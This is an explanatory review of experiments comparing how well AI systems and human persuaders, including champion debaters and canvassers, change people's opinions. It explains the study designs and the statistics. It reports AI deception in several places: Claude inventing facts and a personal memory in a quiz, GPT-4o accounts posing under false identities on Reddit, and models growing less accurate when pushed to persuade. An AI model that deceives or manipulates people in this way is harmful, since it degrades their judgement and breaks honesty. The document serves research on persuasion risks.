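# AI against expert human persuaders: the experimental evidence and what it implies for manipulation

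## What does it mean to out-persuade someone, and how is it measured?

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. Researchers have begun to compare conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, with human persuaders under controlled conditions. In the largest comparison with skilled humans, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that tested AI against ordinary people, champion debaters and professional charity canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than every group.

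One persuader out-persuades another if the people who talk to the first move further toward the persuader's position, on average, than similar people who talk to the second. Individual conversations are not scored as wins or losses, and many people do not move at all.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence that a person could in theory resist, which separates it from coercion. The term covers both rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. The paper classifies deception as manipulation that plants a false belief.

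Other writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, relationship-building and even the founding of new religions. Two people can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether AI is a "superhuman persuader". A broad definition fits the experiments best, in which persuasion includes both fair and unfair methods, and manipulation is the kind that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

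It is hard to define what it means to bypass someone's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews the main attempts. If manipulation must bypass reasoning entirely, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do, then guilt trips and nagging don't count, because the target is thinking about them throughout. If any non-rational influence counts, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not peer pressure, where nobody need be fooled. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes peer pressure but leaves out Iago. A definition that accepts either trickery or pressure covers both cases but doesn't explain what makes them the same kind of thing. After reviewing such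 attempts, Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, suspects that no definition will capture manipulation.

Even with an agreed definition, real conversations would be hard to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An AI system told to raise sales may also find tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human, without having anything like a human intention. Some philosophers would drop intent from the definition. Others would say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that what matters is a lack of care about how the influence works.

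Most experimenters measure how far people move without distinguishing honest persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, are an exception. In nine studies with 10,101 people, they counted manipulative cues in the AI's writing as a proxy for harm in the process, and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm in the outcome. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments can change minds as well as manipulative ones. The other experiments have the same limitation, since their averages count a person moved ten points by true facts the same as a person moved ten points by invented ones.

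### Debates, arguments and conversations

The AI that out-persuaded expert humans did not do so in a formal debate, and the kind of contest it won matters. Readers could easily picture a debating final from the title of Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also opens a discussion of the same research under the subtitle "AIs can out-debate you".

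In a formal debate, judges score the competitors. American policy debate has two teams, eight speeches, cross-examinations and a specialist judge. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, built an AI system for this format and reported that it won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against cases written by humans, with another AI as the judge. Five human debate coaches also rated samples of the system's arguments, but nobody tested whether the arguments changed the minds of members of the public, so "superpersuasive" overstates what the test showed. For IBM's earlier Project Debater, according to Nature Asia, people scored statements from transcripts without knowing who had produced them. Those scores also measure the quality of a performance, and people can admire a speech without believing it.

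A live argument is closer to ordinary persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave each participant a proposition and randomly assigned them a side to defend. The opponent was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Both parties wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. This design does measure opinion, but participants have just spent ten minutes arguing against their opponent's side, which may well make them harder to persuade.

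The main evidence about AI and experts comes from one-to-one attempts to change the mind of a member of the public. This person, the persuadee, has no side to defend and can simply chat, object or ask questions. The persuadee's own answers before and after the conversation determine the result. The champion debaters in the expert comparison had earned their titles in formal debate, but here they tried to persuade people through typed messages. Their defeat is informative because they are practised at marshalling evidence on policy, but it does not show who would win a formal debate.

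### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used the basic design with 76,977 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100. They then held a typed conversation of two to ten turns with an AI instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, and afterwards rated the statements again. The expert comparison used the same procedure but added human persuaders, who waited online while software matched them with persuadees as they arrived. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

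Participants are randomly assigned to an AI or a human persuader. If they could choose, people who like chatbots might pick the AI, and a difference in results could come from differences between the participants instead of the persuaders. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics, stubbornness and traits the researchers did not record. Some differences will remain by chance, but they tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

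To subtract changes that persuasion didn't cause, researchers use an active control, a group that has the same kind of conversation on a neutral topic, with no one trying to persuade them. People's ratings shift a little whenever they answer the same question twice, and a few minutes of pleasant chat might make anyone more agreeable. In the expert comparison, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

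The measured effect of an AI persuader depends on what the control group receives. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their results measure what talking to an AI adds to one-sided reading. The same AI would probably look more persuasive against a control group that had a neutral chat. Comparing headline figures from different experiments therefore requires checking which control each one used.

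Researchers also preregister their studies, which means filing the design, the main outcome and the planned analysis in a public registry before collecting data. Otherwise they could try a dozen analyses and publish the most flattering one, and readers would have no way to tell. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments, but not the follow-up survey they ran in September 2026. Preregistration only guards against selection after the fact, so a preregistered study can still be badly designed.

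### Reading the numbers

Take an invented example. Suppose that 3,000 people rate a policy and chance sends 1,000 of them to each kind of conversation, with these average ratings:

| Conversation (invented numbers) | Before | After | After, minus neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 40 | 41 | – |
| Human persuader | 40 | 47 | 6 |
| AI persuader | 40 | 52 | 11 |

The last column holds the persuasive effect, the average after a persuasive conversation minus the average in the control group:

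AI's effect = 52 − 41 = 11 percentage points (pp)

Human's effect = 47 − 41 = 6 pp

Gap = 11 − 6 = 5 pp

The AI group rose by 12 points, but it would have risen by one point anyway. The control average is subtracted from both groups' scores, so it doesn't affect the gap between them, which is 52 − 47 = 5 points. The neutral chat is therefore needed to measure how well each persuader did, but not to tell which did better.

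Real groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating. If the AI group had started at 42 by chance, part of its final lead would come from that higher starting point. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model that predicts each person's final rating from their starting rating, the issue and the kind of conversation, and they use the estimated effect of the kind of conversation to measure persuasion. The model in the expert comparison also accounts for the same debater holding many conversations, because twenty conversations with one debater provide less evidence about debaters in general than one conversation with each of twenty debaters.

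A percentage point (pp) here is one point on the 0–100 scale, so a gap of 5 pp means that the AI moved people 5 points further on average than the human did. The percentage of people who changed sides can be larger or smaller than 5%. Suppose the AI moves everyone 5 points further. If the human leaves them all at 20 and the AI leaves them all at 25, they are all still opposed. If the human leaves them all at 48 and the AI leaves them all at 53, everyone has crossed the midpoint. Or suppose the two persuaders get the same results with nine people in ten, but the tenth ends at 25 with the human and 75 with the AI. The average gap is again 5 pp, and 10% have switched.

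Hackenburg and colleagues counted how many people switched sides. Among persuadees who began opposed to the stance, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. That is at least 14 more people per hundred opponents, although the AI's average lead over each human group was below 10 percentage points. Simon makes a shift of about 10 points sound small, likening it to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

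Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. In the invented example, the AI's effect is 11 pp and the human's is 6 pp, so the AI's effect is 5 pp larger, or 83% larger. Both figures are correct, but the percentage sounds more impressive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, a difference of 2.94 pp.

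Every such figure is uncertain, because a different 3,000 people would have given slightly different averages. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose, in the invented example, that individual ratings vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 20 points after the model has adjusted for starting views. The standard error of the gap is then √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 0.9, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 5 pp, from 3.2 to 6.8. Zero is well outside this range, so chance is a poor explanation for the AI's lead. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from −0.5 to 10.5. That result would be compatible with no difference and also with a very large one, so it would not show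 that the AI and the humans were equal. The interval accounts only for chance, so even a narrow one does not rule out the possibility that paid survey participants respond differently from other people.

### Attitudes and actions

A rating on a scale is an attitude outcome, which records what people say they think, while a behavioural outcome records what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, on causes from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare, and the researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised signing by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. Because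 each participant either signed or didn't, these percentage points count people, and the second result means about 20 extra signatures for every hundred participants. In the expert comparison's fundraising experiment, where the outcome is a donation, one percentage point is instead one penny of a £1 bonus.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that an AI's skill at changing attitudes predicts its skill at prompting action. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Supplying information about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signatures. These comparisons could have missed a modest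 link, because they had few data points and the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they won. Still, a lead on the 0–100 attitude scale is weak grounds for predicting a lead in signatures or money, so researchers who want to know about action have to measure it. Most earlier studies of AI persuasion measured only attitudes.

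## How did earlier AI systems compare with human persuaders?

Before the comparison with experts, most evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary people, and an AI system had lost the best-known contest against a champion debater.

### Project Debater

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to have it debate a champion on stage. That debate took place in San Francisco on 11 February 2019, in front of about 800 people according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. The system argued that governments should subsidise preschool, and Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships, argued against. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

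Unlike a modern chatbot, the system was a chain of separate components, which Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) describe in *An autonomous debating system*. One component searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made or supported a claim about the motion. Another drew on a library of general arguments that people had written or edited, such as that banning something creates a black market. For rebuttals, the software listed claims the opponent might make, checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for them, and retrieved a reply to any it found. A final component arranged the material into paragraphs using a template.

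Carville and Kahn (2019) reported in *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* that Natarajan won. Before the debate, 79% of the audience already favoured subsidies and only 13% opposed them, so the system could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. VentureBeat (2019) called the mind-changing a draw because 17% of each camp had switched, but the camp in favour was six times as large, so equal percentages would still have given Natarajan more converts. VentureBeat also reported that more than half of the audience said the machine had enriched their knowledge, compared with about 20% for Natarajan, so people can evidently learn more from one speaker and still move toward the other.

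One debate is weak evidence, so Slonim and colleagues also paid crowd workers to score Project Debater on 78 motions. Fifteen people read each opening speech without knowing its source and rated from 1 to 5 whether it was good. Project Debater beat every other automatic system, including versions of GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, but scored significantly below expert human debaters. In a longer test, people read two of its speeches with an expert's opposing speech in between. Their average rating for "decent performance" was 4 or more on 50 of the 78 motions. That test didn't include a human expert in the system's role for comparison, and neither test measured whether readers changed their minds. The system also made some basic mistakes, such as producing arguments about livestock for a motion on artificial insemination.

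Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate lay outside AI's "comfort zone" and that humans still prevailed at it. Large language models, which generate whole speeches without a hand-built chain of components, have since made both the system's design and this conclusion outdated.

### Newer systems in formal debate

Few tests of AI in formal debate involve human opponents, so the evidence that AI has caught up with people is weaker than the models' progress would suggest. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) reports 200 matches among ten human debaters, a system called Agent4Debate and other AI systems, on 66 Chinese-language motions. Agent4Debate performed about as well as the humans in assessments by human judges and an automated one, but ten debaters are too few to say much about debaters in general.

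*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) used Agent4Debate as its baseline. Participants voted before and after hearing a full 20-minute debate, much as the San Francisco audience had, so this test did measure opinion. But it did not compare AI with human persuaders, because AI systems argued both sides.

DeepDebater, the policy-debate system, attempts the most demanding format. Teams of AI agents search a large archive of debate evidence, criticise one another's drafts and write every speech and cross-examination in a round. Human coaches preferred its arguments and evidence to those written by people. However, an AI judge decided all of its simulated wins, and that judge may reward habits of AI writing that would not impress a human judge. The software lets a person take over any speech, so a live match against a human team is possible.

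### GPT-4 against untrained debaters

Persuading one person in a typed exchange is a different task, and AI matched laypeople at it sooner. In the live-argument experiment described earlier, from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants defended an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers recruited 900 Americans online between December 2023 and April 2024 and ran 600 debates on 30 topics, such as whether students should wear uniforms. They paid each participant a flat $3.15, with no bonus for persuading an opponent.

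The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data. The outcome is the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

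Only the last interval excludes zero. The 81.2% rise in the odds is a more modest effect than it sounds. If we paired one participant from each group and ignored ties, the participant who faced the informed GPT-4 would agree more with their opponent in 64.4% of pairs (1.812/2.812). In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Part of that difference arose because people who debated the other three kinds of opponent tended to move toward the side they had been defending.

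The study no longer provides statistically significant evidence that AI can exploit personal data to persuade people, the finding it became known for. The original paper reported that GPT-4 with the data was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to tell. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than untrained humans still stands.

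The humans also had disadvantages. Those who received personal data had only a few minutes per stage to read and use it. Many of the humans were defending a position they didn't hold, although GPT-4 with personal data still led when Salvi and colleagues compared it only with human opponents who believed in their side. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage too, since its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and the humans wrote more.

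### Claude against paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, offered human persuaders bonuses for success because a flat fee gives people little reason to try hard. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 Americans, 888 to take a ten-question quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, and the others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Everyone earned £5, and the 50 most successful human persuaders earned another £10 each. The most accurate quiz takers received the same bonus, so being misled could cost them money.

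For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to push the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew the correct answers, except on questions about future events such as share prices, where they saw the recent trend instead. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The main outcome was how often quiz takers chose the answer the persuader pushed.

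| Persuader's task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp |
| Push the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp |
| Push the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp |

Much of the quiz takers' high accuracy came from what they already knew. Those working alone got 70.2% of answers right. Honest persuasion raised that to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with a human, while deception lowered it to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with a human. Some questions were so easy that honest persuasion could hardly improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues dropped the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, Claude's lead in honest persuasion shrank to 2.7 points, which could be due to chance, but its lead in deception remained.

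Claude's instructions described the quiz as a consenting role-play in which lying was "part of the fun". On a question about Charles Darwin's ship, the *Beagle*, Claude told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS *Endeavour*, and it made up a memory of learning this in a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task named the ship the *Terrier* and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain. Both Claude and human persuaders could invent credentials, but Claude's inventions worked more often. An exploratory analysis of the chats suggests that words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely", account for part of Claude's lead.

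Claude's lead over the humans also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question, by about one point with each later question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude was pushing wrong answers. Quiz takers who had once kept to the right answer against Claude's advice followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Those who had resisted a human in the same way were no less compliant later, so people seem to have learned to distrust Claude in particular, rather than having been harder to persuade all along.

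A second model, DeepSeek v3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did less well. In a follow-up with 559 people, it had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study. It led only in deception, at 34.7% to 28.2%. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so this comparison was not randomized.

About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, as did 91% of those who dealt with Claude, so neither model won by passing for human. The weakness of both studies is that the human persuaders were members of the public recruited online. A £10 bonus can motivate people but not make them skilled persuaders. The expert comparison, in which newer models beat practised persuaders, has since superseded both studies.

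### The covert trial on Reddit

Participants in those experiments knew they were in a study. A University of Zurich team tested AI on people who didn't know, the users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The team used anonymous accounts to post arguments by OpenAI's GPT-4o as if they came from ordinary users. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of a human baseline from the same forum.

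The AI accounts' rank among real users is weak evidence of how well AI argues. Researchers cannot randomly assign a forum's users to an AI or a human, so the accounts and the users they outranked may have answered different people on different topics. Ordinary users are an easy benchmark to beat, since many probably comment casually. People who post on the forum have also asked to be challenged, so they may be easier to persuade than most.

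False identities complicate the result further. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers who changed their minds may have been deferring to invented personal experience. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of skilled argument from the effect of the false identities.

The Zurich team abandoned its study after a public backlash over its ethics. The people who argued with the accounts had not agreed to take part, and could not have, because the accounts concealed both the AI and the experiment. Liu and colleagues also had an AI lie to people, but their participants had consented to a study, knew that their partner might be an AI and might mislead them, and learned the truth at the end.

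Linch agrees that the trial was unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, since anyone who uses AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie and won't ask permission. That is a fair point about the setting, but the trial still lacked a control group. The case for GPT-4o's persuasiveness no longer depends on the trial, because GPT-4o was one of the models that outperformed people in the expert comparison.

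### Why the averages showed parity

Reviews that pooled the early studies found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), Huang and Wang combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, in which the AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Humans did have an advantage in how people perceived the communicator or message and in what people intended to do, and this advantage was larger in samples aged 25 to 40, according to a summary from CityU, a university in Hong Kong. Because the review appeared within about a year of ChatGPT's release, it provides little evidence about conversations with systems of that kind.

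*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only studies that directly compared large language models with humans. It included 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. To combine outcomes on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The quiz gap of 7.6 points, for example, would be a g of roughly 0.38, because quiz takers' scores had a spread of about 20 points. The pooled result was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

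That interval describes the average, but individual results differed widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about 76% of the variation among them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average near zero can therefore hide opposite results. As an invented example, suppose AI was less persuasive than humans by 0.1 in each of seven experiments with static messages, and more persuasive by 0.2 in each of five with live conversation. With equal weights, AI's average advantage would be (5 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1)/12, or only 0.025.

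The review's actual mix of estimates resembled that example in some respects. Seven of the 12 estimates came from static messages, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. Two measured only how effective people thought a message was. The newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. Three of the estimates came from the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz, so the review is not a separate check on those experiments.

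The review included too few studies to show that conversation made the difference. The model, format and subject did not significantly predict the results when each was analysed alone. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed all three together, live conversation scored almost half a standard deviation higher than static messages. But in the same analysis GPT-3 came out more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that fitting five comparisons to 12 data points can easily produce patterns out of noise. The direct comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence. In it, GPT-4o persuaded more in conversation than in a fixed message.

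The small, ageing set of studies thus supported the conclusion that AI was about as persuasive as humans. That conclusion was a poor guide to models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested only in live conversation. It also left open how AI would compare with skilled persuaders. Salvi and colleagues had suggested testing competitive debaters, political campaigners and professional communicators, but finding and motivating such people is harder than recruiting survey participants.

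## How were expert persuaders recruited, paid and prepared to face AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 persuadees and 295 human persuaders. In the summary of a March 2026 talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, Hackenburg (2026) described the AI's opponents as "increasingly elite human persuaders", culminating in championship debaters. The finished series also includes professional canvassers. Testing several skill levels, rather than champions alone, can show whether the AI's lead shrinks as its opponents improve.

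### How the conversations worked

Live matching required human persuaders to be online when persuadees arrived, so the researchers collected data on their custom web application during set four-hour windows each day. The persuader and persuadee had to take turns typing, for up to ten turns, and the persuadee could end the conversation after the second turn. In the three policy experiments, conversations lasted a median of seven turns and 14 minutes.

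The persuadees came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and earned about £12 an hour. In the policy experiments they could return for up to five sessions, each on a different issue, so fewer than 7,000 people produced nearly 19,000 conversations. Hiding whether the partner was a person or a machine made it less likely that persuadees' opinions of AI in general would affect the results, but they still could, because a very fast or very long reply can reveal that the partner is an AI.

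Each policy conversation concerned one of ten stances. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy, even though it costs taxpayers money and leaves the country with an unelected head of state. Another was that the UK should abolish the two-child benefit cap, which limits some welfare payments to a family's first two children, even if welfare spending rises. A third was that the UK should back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up some territory. Every stance included a drawback, so persuadees saw at least one objection from the start. Persuaders always argued for the stance they were given, and nobody argued for abolishing the monarchy, for example, so the results don't show how AI and humans would compare on the opposite sides.

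The experiments used six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the policy experiments, the researchers instructed all of them to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had changed attitudes most in their earlier study of 19 models. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* contrasts this strategy with telling stories or appealing to people's morals. It also reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was instructed to favour facts over other tactics. Using the strategy is therefore a sensible way to test how persuasive AI can be, but it doesn't show how persuasive AI would be if it had to be accurate.

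The fundraising experiment used only Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves.

### Who the human persuaders were

The groups in the table overlap, so their sizes add up to more than 295.

| Group | People | How they qualified | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited on Prolific | No selection for persuasive skill |
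| Selected laypeople | 87 | Survived a four-round persuasion tournament | Tiered prize pool |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | £1,000 cash bonuses, choice of issues, research in advance, hours of live practice |
| Coached debaters | 43 | Returned from the elite debaters | Coaching before they faced the AI again |
| Canvassers, on policy | 19 | Worked for a UK fundraising firm | £140 an hour, same prize pool as the selected laypeople, seven days' notice of the issues, no paid preparation |
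| Canvassers, on donations | 18 | Worked for the same firm | £140 an hour, same prize structure, a charity the firm had raised money for |

The random laypeople resemble the human opponents in most earlier studies, so including them helps readers compare the new experiments with the old ones. They also provide a baseline for judging how much the experts' skill mattered.

Hackenburg and colleagues found the selected laypeople through a separate online tournament, which they also preregistered. About one in 13 of the 1,154 entrants got through all four rounds. The tournament selected people by their performance in it, whereas a debating title or a job in fundraising is only indirect evidence that someone can persuade a stranger by typing.

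Luck also affects who does well in a tournament. In the invented example used earlier to explain confidence intervals, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points. If a persuader held ten conversations with that much variation, the standard error of their average would be 20/√10, or about 6.3 points, and a mediocre persuader could easily look like an excellent one. Requiring good results in four rounds makes this less likely, but some of the 87 probably qualified partly because their persuadees were easy to persuade. This luck would not have inflated their results against the AI, because those came from new conversations, but it means that "one in 13" somewhat exaggerates how exceptional they were.

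The 56 elite debaters had the strongest credentials in argument. They were used to building a case quickly and answering objections, but in competition they have to convince judges. In the expert comparison, they also had to find out what a particular persuadee thought and why. *This House Debates AI* tested 20 experienced debaters in something closer to their usual format, 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Five independent raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 contestants on average score.

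Of the 56 debaters, 43 came back for the coaching experiment, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. Those who returned may have been keener or more confident than those who didn't, so they are not necessarily typical of the original group.

Professional canvassers have practical experience that debaters may lack. The 19 in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. Hackenburg and colleagues chose canvassers because earlier field experiments had shown that they can durably shift political attitudes through long personal conversations. This group doesn't perfectly match those studies, though, because its members worked for a firm that raises money for causes, and asking strangers for a donation differs from asking them to support a higher state pension age.

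The final experiment gave the canvassers a more familiar task, persuading people to donate to charity. The firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, and the researchers picked that charity to give the canvassers the best chance of success. Unfamiliarity with the task is therefore a much weaker explanation for their loss in fundraising than for their loss on policy.

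The researchers aimed for about 1,000 completed conversations per human group, or about eight for each random layperson, 18 for each elite debater and more than 50 for each canvasser. A canvasser's average is therefore more reliable than a layperson's, but the 19 canvassers all came from one firm and are a narrow sample of the profession.

### Money and preparation

In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best human persuaders earned an extra £10, whereas the elite debaters could earn bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour, nearly 12 times what the people they tried to persuade received, and also competed for prizes. Low pay is therefore unlikely to explain why the experts lost.

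Some persuaders could also earn a bonus that depended on how they compared with the AI:

Bonus = £15 × (human's effect ÷ AI's effect)

Suppose the AI moves people by 12 pp on average and a human persuader moves them by 6 pp. The human is half as effective and earns £15 × 6/12, or £7.50. A human who matched the AI would earn the full £15. The same human performance earns less when the AI is more persuasive. If the AI had moved people by only 8 pp, the human's 6 pp would have earned £11.25.

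The prizes reward persuaders for doing better than other humans, so a persuader can win money while losing to the AI, and one far behind the leaders has little reason to keep trying. The £15 bonus formula pays something for every improvement, even to people with no chance of a prize.

The debaters also chose their issues, researched them in advance and went through hours of live, structured practice. They could have gained an unfair advantage over the AI by choosing issues on which people are easy to persuade, so the researchers' statistical model adjusts for the issue.

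Canvassers received the issues a week ahead but weren't paid to study them, so how well they knew the arguments about, say, the return of the Parthenon Marbles probably depended on how much of their own time they were willing to spend. The prizes gave them some reason to prepare, and their expertise was supposed to come from practice rather than research. Still, paying them to prepare would have been a cheap way to remove a doubt about their result on policy, one that doesn't apply to the debaters' result.

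### Was the contest fair?

Debaters and canvassers normally speak. Canvassers can use tone of voice, smile, and notice when someone is about to walk away, and debaters can use timing and emphasis. These skills are of little use in a text chat. The AI had no comparable disadvantage, because people ordinarily use chatbots by text.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be more persuasive by voice, on video or face to face, where rapport may matter more. They also cite two studies that give reason to doubt the difference would be large. One found political messages only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. The other found that adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

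This reply only partly answers the objection. A small difference between video and text shows that the medium matters little for a prepared political message, but not that a canvasser who has had thousands of spoken conversations loses little by having to type. The listening study concerns one technique within video conversations and doesn't compare video with text. The June version of the paper was called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the November 2026 revision narrowed that claim by adding "in text-based dialogue" to the title.

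The interface also limited what human persuaders could do within text. The software blocked pasting, and nobody could type while waiting for the other person's message. The block on pasting was probably meant to stop human persuaders from submitting text written by a chatbot, which would have ruined the comparison, but it also stopped them from pasting in their own notes. Someone who had spent a week assembling figures on the pension age would have had to retype them in each conversation. Outside the laboratory, a person who persuades by text for a living would presumably keep a file of tested paragraphs to paste in.

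The rule about waiting had a similar effect. While the persuadee was writing, a human persuader could think about what to say next but could not start drafting it. An AI doesn't need to draft ahead, because it can produce several paragraphs in seconds. In the first experiment, the elite debaters' messages averaged about 51 words and took about 92 seconds, or roughly 33 words a minute including time spent reading and thinking. Allowing them to paste and draft ahead might have raised that rate considerably. The amount of information in a conversation was closely associated with how persuasive it was, so these restrictions may have made the humans less persuasive. But the restrictions are unlikely to explain the whole gap in output, because a persuader who adapts to each reply can't paste everything.

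Feedback was also unequal. Before the coaching experiment, no group of human persuaders saw the persuadees' final ratings, so they never learned how far they had moved anyone. At work, a canvasser knows at once whether a stranger has signed up, and a debater hears the judges' decision. In the experiments, a friendly persuadee who had not moved at all could look like a success, so a canvasser would learn much less from 50 of these conversations than from 50 at work. The selected laypeople could presumably tell from surviving the tournament that they were doing something right, but not what it was.

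The AI models benefited indirectly from feedback, because their instructions came from earlier research that had measured which strategies change attitudes most. The first experiment therefore compared people relying on their training and intuition with models that had been given a tested strategy. This was realistic in one sense, because anyone using AI to persuade can look up the same research. But it did not fully test how persuasive skilled humans could become, and the coaching experiment was designed to address that gap.

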